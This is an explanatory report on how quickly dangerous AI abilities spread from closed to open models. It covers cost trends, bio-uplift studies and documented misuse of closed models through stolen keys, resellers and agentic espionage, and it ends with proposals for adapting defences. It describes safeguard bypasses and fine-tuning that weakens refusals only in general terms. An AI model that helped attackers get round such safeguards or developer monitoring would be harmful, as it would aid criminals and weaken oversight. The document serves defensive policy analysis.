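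What held the novices back is also disputed. If they lacked manual skill, better models might make little difference. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the reassuring result for 2025 models may not apply to the models people can download now.

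AISI's internal studies suggest that models help novices more than the trial found. AISI reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the task where they looked for one. AISI gives few details of its studies, so it is difficult to tell whether the models, the tasks or the participants explain the difference.

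In the meantime, developers have strengthened their biology safeguards as a precaution. *BioTIER* (2026) attributes this to evidence that models could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic does not think Claude Opus 4.8 has reached the company's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon and help for experts.

A practical lag in biology would have to be measured from the date a closed model first enabled a novice to do the laboratory work. Public evidence does not establish that date, so the short lag on written tests can't be used as a substitute for the practical lag. The adaptation window can still be open, because defenders can act on a forecast.

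Specialised biology models need their own estimate of the lag. Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, is open-weight, so attackers would not have to wait for an open copy. Its developers left some data out of its training to make it safer. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that this may not keep harmful abilities out, though it tested only one model and a limited range of viruses.

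### Scams and other harms that need no frontier model

For some harms, the frontier hardly matters. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that attackers already use AI to copy websites and to improve phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Sanabria has seen little sign that they routinely use it to find new software flaws. They probably avoid the extra work because flaws that are several years old still let them in. This is one practitioner's reading of the evidence, but it suggests that many ordinary criminals would gain little from a better model until it could do the whole job for them.

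A phishing email needs only fluent, plausible text. Meta's Llama model could already write that when it leaked in 2023, before AISI began testing models in November of that year. The time to prepare for AI-written phishing may therefore have run out before anyone was measuring the lag, and the same may be true of some voice fraud. A lag of four or seven months at the frontier gives defenders no extra time against an ability criminals already have.

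The estimates below are for 2026. They are rough, and the bottlenecks will differ from one attacker to another.

| Harm | Ability required from AI | Bottleneck outside AI | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled hacker works faster | Short, separate hacking tasks | The hacker's own planning | 4 to 5 months |
| Criminals take over computers through a known flaw | A complete working exploit | Reaching people who have not updated their software | About 5 months |
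| A beginner attacks a weakly defended network | Dozens of steps in a row without help | A first way into the network | About 7 months |
| A novice makes a dangerous virus | Accurate advice over weeks of laboratory work | Practical skill, equipment and materials | From almost none to a few months on written tests; unknown in practice |
| Phishing | Fluent text and copied websites | Reaching victims and collecting the money | None left |

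## How fast does a fixed level of ability become cheap?

The spread of a model depends on whether a company can afford to train and publish it and whether others, including attackers, can afford to run it. Both costs fall quickly for any fixed level of ability. Mid-range estimates suggest that the computing needed for training falls by a factor of three to ten each year, and the price of running a model has often fallen faster. Models that run on a single gaming graphics card have matched the benchmark scores of frontier models released about a year earlier or less.

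Training is a one-off expense, and for a given level of ability it shrinks as developers find better methods and data and as chips get cheaper. Users pay the running cost every time they use a model, and it falls partly because small models come to match older, larger ones. The cost of the hardware needed to run a model depends mostly on memory, because a computer has to hold all of the model's weights at once to run it at a useful speed.

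### Training a model to a set level

If a cost starts at *C*₀ and halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The best-known estimate of *h* for language models is eight months. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. They fitted an equation in which a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow and as the years pass. They measured improvement in methods by the effect of the passing years, with size and data held constant.

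OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million training GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If the training cost for a fixed level of ability halves every eight months, a model as capable as GPT-4 would cost 100 × 2^(−24/8), or $12.5 million, to train two years later. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, so the two-year cost could be from $4 million to $30 million.

That calculation assumes the price of computing stays the same, but Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years. The two improvements multiply, so their rates add, giving 1/*h* = 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6, and the cost in dollars halves every six months. Reaching GPT-4's level would then cost about $6 million after two years and $100,000 after five, if the trend lasted that long. GPT-3 roughly fits this pattern. It cost at least $4.6 million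 to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a halving time of about seven months.

Most newer estimates are faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the ECI and combined its scores with data on training. Epoch AI reports the result as a roughly sixfold yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed level of ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of about 3.5, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. This figure includes post-training, in which developers improve a finished base model, but part of the calculation relies on only two families of models.

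The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a trend line to the models that set a new low for the computing needed to reach that level. The computing needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year in an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement.

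At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50.

The last column below applies each rate to the $100 million model and leaves out cheaper chips:

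| Source | Yearly fall in training computing | Halving time in months | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 18 | $39 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 8 | $12.5 million |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 7 | $8 million |
| Epoch AI, from the ECI | 6-fold | 5 | $3 million |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 4 | $1 million |
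| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 | $28,000 to $390,000 |

MIRI's measure is the most relevant to the lag because it tracks how cheaply anyone can reach a level of ability that someone else has already reached. But it is very noisy. Each line is based on only a handful of models, and Ho notes that this method has sometimes produced figures as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. MIRI itself expects a change of about 20-fold over the following year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. The 2024 estimate assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, and Ho accepts that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the published one.

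### Do small developers get the same savings?

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it is probably wrong.

The 2024 study implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model and undid its improvements one at a time to see how much computing each had saved. Together, these improvements saved less than a factor of ten. From other published work, they estimated that the improvements they had not tested would contribute less than another factor of ten. The combined gain at small scale is therefore less than 100-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

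They think the rest appears only in large training runs. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. By their extrapolation, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain (measured on a logarithmic scale). Both changes help more in larger training runs.

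If they are right, the halving formula underestimates how long it takes to reach very low costs. Each halving shrinks the training run, and the best methods help smaller runs less. It would then take more than five years for the cost of training a GPT-4 equivalent to fall to $100,000.

But their experiments used tiny models, so they had to extrapolate by a factor of at least 100,000 to reach the scale of real ones. They also focused on model design, while Ho suspects that most of the efficiency gains came from better training data. He points out that in the year before he wrote, models improved a lot without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Good data can also help small developers, particularly if a stronger model generated it.

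### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Falling costs don't necessarily let small developers catch up, because the improvements that let more developers reach a given level of ability (the access effect) also let the leaders reach higher levels (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a leading company, a smaller firm and an individual, none of whom can yet afford to train a model with a new ability. As training gets cheaper, the company can train one first, then the firm, then the individual, by which time the company is far ahead.

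The halving formula shows how long the others wait. If the leader first reached the ability with a training run costing *L*, a developer with a budget of *B* can match it after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*L*/*B*)

If a leader spends $100 million to reach an ability and the cost of reaching it halves every six months, a firm with $10 million can reach it 20 months after the leader, a firm with $1 million after 40 months and an individual with $10,000 after nearly seven years. If the leader spends twice as much to get the ability sooner, everyone else's wait grows by six months, so heavy spending at the frontier can give defenders more warning.

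The leading developers keep spending more. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year and investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better methods, that multiplies to about elevenfold a year. A developer with a fixed budget gains only from cheaper computing and better methods, which together give 4.5-fold a year. Leaders can also keep their best methods secret, as they increasingly have since GPT-4. Small developers would struggle to rediscover these methods because, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances took a lot of computing to develop and test.

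The waits in this example are much longer than the four to six months by which open models trail closed ones. If the cost of reaching a given level halves every six months, developers of open models who reach it four months after the leaders would spend over 60 per cent as much as the leaders did. If it halves every two months, as MIRI estimates, they could spend a quarter as much. They probably spend far less than the leaders, in which case the faster estimates fit them better, at least for performance on benchmarks.

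Pilz and colleagues expect the developers that spend the most to encounter dangerous abilities first, since most of these abilities probably require a very capable model. But without thorough testing, a company might discover what its model can do only after the public has it, and defenders would get no early warning.

Some dangerous abilities may need little computing from the start. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. If a similar specialised model proved useful for designing weapons, a small team might build it before any large company had warned of the danger.

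Cheaper training also weakens rules that cover only large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that such rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

All these waits end early if someone publishes the weights of a model with the ability, because nobody else then has to pay to train one.

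### Running a model

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. For a range of scores on six benchmarks, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that had reached each score by each date, and fitted a trend to the prices. The price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The median was a factor of 50, which means the price halved about every two months.

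Epoch AI's data show how large the differences are:

| Fixed level of ability | First price per million tokens | Later price | Trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, programming | $3.25 (June 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 9-fold |
| GPT-3, general knowledge | $60 (November 2021) | $0.07 (October 2024) | 12-fold |
| GPT-4, advanced science questions | $37.50 (March 2023) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 40-fold |
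| GPT-4o, advanced science questions | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.12 (December 2024) | 900-fold |

The 900-fold trend comes from four models released within seven months, so projecting it over several years would be rash. Three of the four rows end with the same small model, Microsoft's Phi 4. If Phi 4 was trained on questions like those in the benchmark, the price of real ability would look lower than it is. Prices did generally fall faster towards the end of the period. The median trend rises to 200-fold a year when only data from 2024 onwards is used, though Epoch AI doubts that the fastest falls will continue.

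Other measurements show a slower decline. *The Price of Progress* estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. It also cites research finding that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about threefold on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest. The average for all tasks is therefore little help to a defender who needs to know how fast one particular ability is becoming cheap.

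Prices can also fall because companies compete harder, which doesn't make it cheaper for an attacker to run their own copy of a model. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* finds that prices fell much less for models with open licences than for all models together. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the MIT paper *The Price of Progress* tried to remove the effect of competition by looking only at open models. After allowing for cheaper chips, it found about a threefold gain a year, close to the 2024 estimate for training.

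All of these figures hold ability constant. Price lists show a much slower decline, because companies keep putting better models into the same price bracket. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. A security team that budgets from price lists would underestimate how fast last year's abilities are getting cheaper for attackers.

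### Fitting a model on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. The lag depended on the benchmark:

| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 |

The card in question, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 in the binary units that computers use. That memory has to hold three things:

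memory used = weights + working memory for the text + overhead

Compressed to about half a byte each, 40 billion weights take up 20 gigabytes. The working memory, which stores what the model has read and written so far, takes 6.6 gigabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens, and overhead takes another 2. The total is just under 29 gigabytes, which is why Epoch AI put the newer card's limit at 40 billion weights. The previous card, with 24 gigabytes, could hold 27 billion. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion weights and would need at least 13 of the newer cards for the weights alone, which would cost over $30,000 at the 2025 price.

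The newer card's extra memory helped, but small models had also improved a lot. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, models that fit on a gaming card gained 125 points a year, while frontier models gained 80.

The longer a model's answer, the smaller the model that fits on a gaming card. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens before it finishes, its working memory grows to about 15 units, and the card has room for only about 25 billion weights. Attacks that take dozens of steps need long reasoning like this, so the lag for them is probably longer than the general lag for gaming cards.

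A more recent forecast is less dramatic than the 2025 finding. In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, by late 2027, and he called this prediction conservative. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. If Osman is right, that level of ability will take about two years to get from the frontier to a gaming card. Toner gives roughly the same estimate for getting from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end laptop.

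### Long tasks, scarce chips and rented computers

A long task can be expensive even when tokens are cheap, because an agent working for hours may use millions of them. The Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 wrote cost roughly $1,000 each. If that price fell five- to tenfold in a year, the range in *The Price of Progress*, the same exploit would cost $100 to $200. Criminals who can pay $1,000 don't need to wait for the price to fall, but a budget of $100,000 would then buy 500 to 1,000 exploits instead of 100, and defenders would have to deal with many more attacks at once.

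The cost of running a model may hardly matter for a catastrophic attack. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* observes that the tasks models do today cost so little that the price would not stop anyone if any of them were catastrophically risky. Running costs could delay misuse only if the dangerous task took far more computing than today's tasks do.

Shortages can slow the decline or reverse it for a while. In June 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's finding that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply. Scarce memory would affect home users especially badly, because memory determines which models fit on their cards. Under the halving formula, a doubling in the price of a card would cancel one halving of the cost,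 which is eight months of progress at the 2024 rate and two months at MIRI's. This would help defenders a little, but they could not rely on it, since prices may come down again.

Supply is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do nearly twice as much agent work as a year earlier.

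Most users don't need to buy a graphics card. They can rent a server by the hour or pay a hosting company a few dollars per million tokens to run an open model, so people on ordinary budgets can afford to use a large open model as soon as someone hosts it. The lag for gaming cards matters mainly for people who don't want any company to be able to see what they are doing or cut them off.

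## Can people misuse a closed model before an open one catches up?

Yes. Spies, criminals and political activists have all used closed models in attacks while open models were months behind the frontier. The developer of a closed model can block requests, close accounts and warn victims, but this takes time, during which the attacker can keep using the model.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. Its threat intelligence team had found and stopped the campaign, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from scouting networks to gathering data to steal. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that they targeted about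 30 organisations and that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The targets included government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers broke into only a few of them.

AISI estimated that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks for most of 2025. If Claude was then near the frontier, a group that relied on downloaded models would have had to wait until some time in 2026 for the same help. The attackers got it sooner by using a closed model, but they sent their requests through a company that could read them and cut off the attackers' access.

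Many others have taken the same risk. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. About two thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

### Ordinary accounts

The easiest way to misuse a closed model is through an ordinary account. The developer can see the requests and refuse them, but it can't always tell how an answer will be used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese company whose dating apps used more than 4,700 Claude-powered characters posing as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, they talked with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, with no sign that the company was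 deceiving its customers.

A ban also can't undo help someone has already received. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic closed the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

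### How well safeguards hold

By late 2025, AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, each time with a method that worked for many kinds of harmful request. The answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so someone who defeats a model's safeguards can use nearly all of its ability.

Getting past a closed model's safeguards has become much harder in some areas. AISI tested the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and over seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. A state or a rich criminal gang can easily afford seven hours of an expert's time, but many other people can't. The developer is also more likely to notice a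 long series of attempts.

Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. AISI often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects, and some recent systems failed against simple attacks that anyone could look up. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat. In a public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the developer's effort on safeguards matters most, so two equally capable closed models can give attackers very different amounts of help.

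### Customisation services

Some developers let customers pay to customise a closed model. The customer supplies examples, the developer trains a version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the developer's servers. This training can weaken the model's refusals as well as improve its skills. AISI warns that this kind of access may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

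When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer keeps more control than it would have over published weights. It can inspect the training examples, monitor how the customer uses the fine-tuned model and delete it. But it may not recognise a harmful purpose from the examples alone. There is little public evidence on how often people misuse these services, so it is hard to say how much they shorten the time society has to adapt.

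### Stolen and resold access

Attackers can also use accounts that belong to other people. Businesses connect their software to a closed model with a key, which works like a password, and they sometimes leave keys exposed in apps or public code. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In other attacks, suspected associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks.

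In these cases, the developer can still see the requests and cancel the key. But the requests seem to come from a legitimate customer, who pays for them, so the developer may take longer to notice and may not learn who sent them.

People who can't steal keys can buy access from resellers who use stolen or falsely registered accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a professional trade in anonymous access to premium models, with automated systems for opening new accounts. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude instead gave its customers a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

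Bans often don't last. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries the company doesn't serve. Anthropic began investigating when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The operator regained access within days and later had the platform send biology requests to other, more permissive models. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm, since such research can also help with vaccines and treatments.

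Safeguards can limit which models a person gets to use. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals got help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because filters on the stronger models blocked the work. Both models came out in 2025, and Anthropic found the case in May 2026. By then, the best open model had overtaken GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, in general ability. When filters work this well, how soon someone gets better help probably depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

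### Stolen weights

If thieves copied a closed model's weights, the developer would lose the same controls as if it had published the weights, even if it noticed the break-in. The thieves would still need powerful servers to run the model, and they might keep it to themselves, so a theft would not necessarily give everyone access.

None of the cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved a successful theft of model weights. In the closest case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, and a successful one would have let the criminal use the model but not copy it.

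Restricted releases have a similar weakness, because each partner with access gives attackers another organisation to try to break into. According to a headline on the news site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI days after its launch. If the report is right, Anthropic could still cut that group off.

### What the threat reports leave out

Developers can count only the misuse they detect, and they detect some of it by luck. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside investigators. OpenAI (2025) connected some accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the accounts' users had posted evidence of their work on Telegram. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in developers' reports.

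Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use several models for different parts of the work. In May 2026, Google reported the first case it had identified of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit let someone who already had a user's password skip the second login check. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it and warned the maker, possibly in time to prevent any attacks. Google inferred from the style of the code that the attackers had used an AI model, but it doesn't think the model was Gemini. If the model was open, the case isn't an example of misuse through early access to a closed service.

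Many people who misuse closed models may not need a frontier model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts about data centres and American tariffs. The posts attracted almost no attention. OpenAI couldn't tell why the groups had chosen an American model when Chinese influence operators also run open-weight models on their own machines. In October 2026, OpenAI closed other accounts linked to Russian and Iranian propaganda (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). An open model could probably have written much of this material.

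Attackers who do benefit from a better model seem to gain mostly speed and scale. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that attackers were using its models to do familiar things faster and had not gained new offensive abilities. Anthropic's September 2026 report also found no operation that relied on an entirely new kind of attack, but it describes individuals running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild any that was detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one of them. Defences that depend on attackers being slow or short of staff could therefore fail before anyone invents a new kind of attack.

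### One model, two releases

Anthropic tried to make a powerful model widely available without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. In April 2026, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. On 9 June, it released the first public model of this class, Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Vetted users could get the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5.

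Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. If a request appears to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities through distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It deliberately made the classifiers strict, so they also catch harmless requests, and at launch they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry.

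Anthropic also began keeping all requests to models of this class for 30 days, including those from business customers. Some customers had previously used services that kept no records, and the virology platform had relied on one to hide what its users were asking. The records let investigators look for patterns across many requests, but they also reduce privacy for everyone else.

The early test results were better than those AISI had published for older models, although the tests were not the same. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request. AISI made progress towards such a method during a short first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out these methods completely, and it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they cause large-scale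 harm. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both versions soon after the launch.

By September, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come near Mythos Preview in cyber ability in August. Unless Anthropic missed some serious misuse, most criminals who wanted hacking help at about this level probably first had access to it through the open model. But the classifiers cover only some subjects. Fable 5 has been on sale since June, and its general programming skills are also useful to people who write malware.

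### A window that closes by degrees

Society has less time to adapt to some attackers than to others. A state or a well-funded gang may get some use out of a new closed model soon after its public launch, if it is willing to lose accounts and perhaps reveal its targets. A less skilled criminal can buy access from a reseller, but may get a weaker model or lose access halfway through an attack. A novice seeking help with a biological weapon faces some of the strongest safeguards and may have to wait for an open model.

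Defences against well-resourced attackers may therefore need to be ready by the day a closed model goes on public sale. Defenders may have longer to prepare for large-scale crime, but they can't assume they have until an open model catches up.

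## What is the proposal for using the lag?

The proposal is to accept that dangerous AI abilities will eventually spread, and to use the time before they do to build defences. Toner, who made the case in April 2025, is willing to hold an ability back for a while if that gives defenders longer to prepare, but she objects to plans that depend on holding it back forever.

### Why permanent denial gets harder

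Toner was answering an argument she often hears from people who work on AI safety. AI is getting better at programming and science, so at some point it could make hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new biological weapon much easier. Some terrorists will try, society can't yet reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. Supporters of the argument conclude that the only safe course is to keep such models away from nearly everyone. They call this nonproliferation, after the policy of limiting which countries have nuclear weapons.

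Toner accepts this argument's premises but not its conclusion. Hacking a power grid takes a fixed level of AI capability, which more people can reach every year. A government trying to deny that capability to everyone therefore has to watch more and more people, and its controls become more invasive and less effective.

She compares this with uranium. Nuclear controls have worked fairly well because a bomb needs a lot of highly enriched uranium, which only specialised plants can make. If a bomb needed less of it every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

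Toner thinks that showing controls will fail does nothing to reduce the danger. She therefore disagrees with some supporters of open models, who conclude that governments should leave the technology alone because controls will fail.

### How Toner would spend the time

Many of her suggested defences don't involve AI. In cyber security, she would teach the companies that run power and water systems what attacks to expect and help them change how they work. She would encourage developers to build defensive tools with the best models and get those tools into widely used software before attackers have similar models. She also wants plans for recovering from a major attack on the whole economy.

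For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for custom-made DNA and monitoring more closely for outbreaks. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, fund vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many diseases, and prepare factories to produce them quickly. She is not an expert in either field and offers these lists only as a sketch.

In a 2025 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner says that getting simple tools to the people who run water plants may matter more than what the best model can do. She expects a dangerous transition even if AI ends up helping defenders more than attackers, because a teenager can attack someone with a new model almost as soon as it comes out, while thousands of infrastructure companies have to work through very old code.

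There are two ways to lengthen the adaptation window. One is to delay attackers' access through limited, targeted restrictions. Toner counts the present lag between closed and open models as a useful delay of this kind. The other is to get earlier warning by forecasting specific AI abilities better. For example, companies can run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

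Some evidence suggests that forecasting can work. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that researchers predicted in early 2025 that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at that point, and Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93 per cent. But a programming score is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could help someone do. In cyber security, a defender who relied on Epoch AI's earlier trend would have expected Mythos Preview's abilities about seven months later than they appeared.

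Toner's argument does not apply to frontier targets. She still sees a use for chip export controls there, although they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, not AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control. People have a lot of experience adapting to technologies that help criminals, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

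She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation worry at least as much about takeover as about misuse. When she presses them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her position. They still disagree with her largely about what happens after the delay.

### From use to harm to impact

Bernardi and colleagues had already given a more systematic account of what adaptation could involve. They describe five stages by which AI causes damage: someone develops an AI ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Safeguards and restricted release act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

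They call measures that make harmful use harder or riskier avoidance. Defence reduces the chance that the use succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI for spear phishing, which means sending deceptive emails written for a particular person. The target here is an arms manufacturer:

| Stage | What happens | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
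| Use | The criminal has a model write emails to named employees | Avoidance: make staff contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open the files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | Remedy: keep some false documents among the real ones, and give experts reasons not to work for that state |

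None of these responses requires knowing which model the criminal used, and all would also work against emails written without AI. Staff training becomes less useful as AI improves and the emails come to look perfect, but the approval rule still works because the criminal has to deceive a second person.

Several imperfect measures can add up to good protection. If each of the three stages independently stopped half of the attacks that reached it, only one attack in eight would do its full damage. In practice, the same weakness may cause more than one measure to fail, so the real share would probably be higher.

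Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, finds and compares possible responses, then puts the best ones in place and measures whether they work, using the results in the next round. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Information for the cycle can come from records of large training runs, tests before a model's release, data on how people use it, and reports of incidents. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested early in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

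Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as an addition to safeguards and other controls on models. They compare this to climate change, where countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that about 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Unlike Toner, they also apply their framework to the risk that people gradually lose control by handing important decisions to AI. Their suggested responses include requiring human approval for some decisions and protecting whistleblowers.

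The blog post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road safety to show that adaptation can work. Road deaths rose with the number of cars for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though car numbers kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. The example is less encouraging about speed, because deaths began to fall only decades after cars became common, while open models follow closed ones within months.

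### The case for keeping dangerous AI scarce

Toner singles out *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, as the clearest case for nonproliferation. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The nonproliferation part of their strategy aims to keep catastrophic abilities from terrorists and small rogue states. Their separate plan for rivalry between great powers relies on the threat of sabotage.

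The first of its three parts is compute security, which means treating advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence and would have to report where each chip goes, and inspectors would check that it was still there. Chips could also transmit their location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad.

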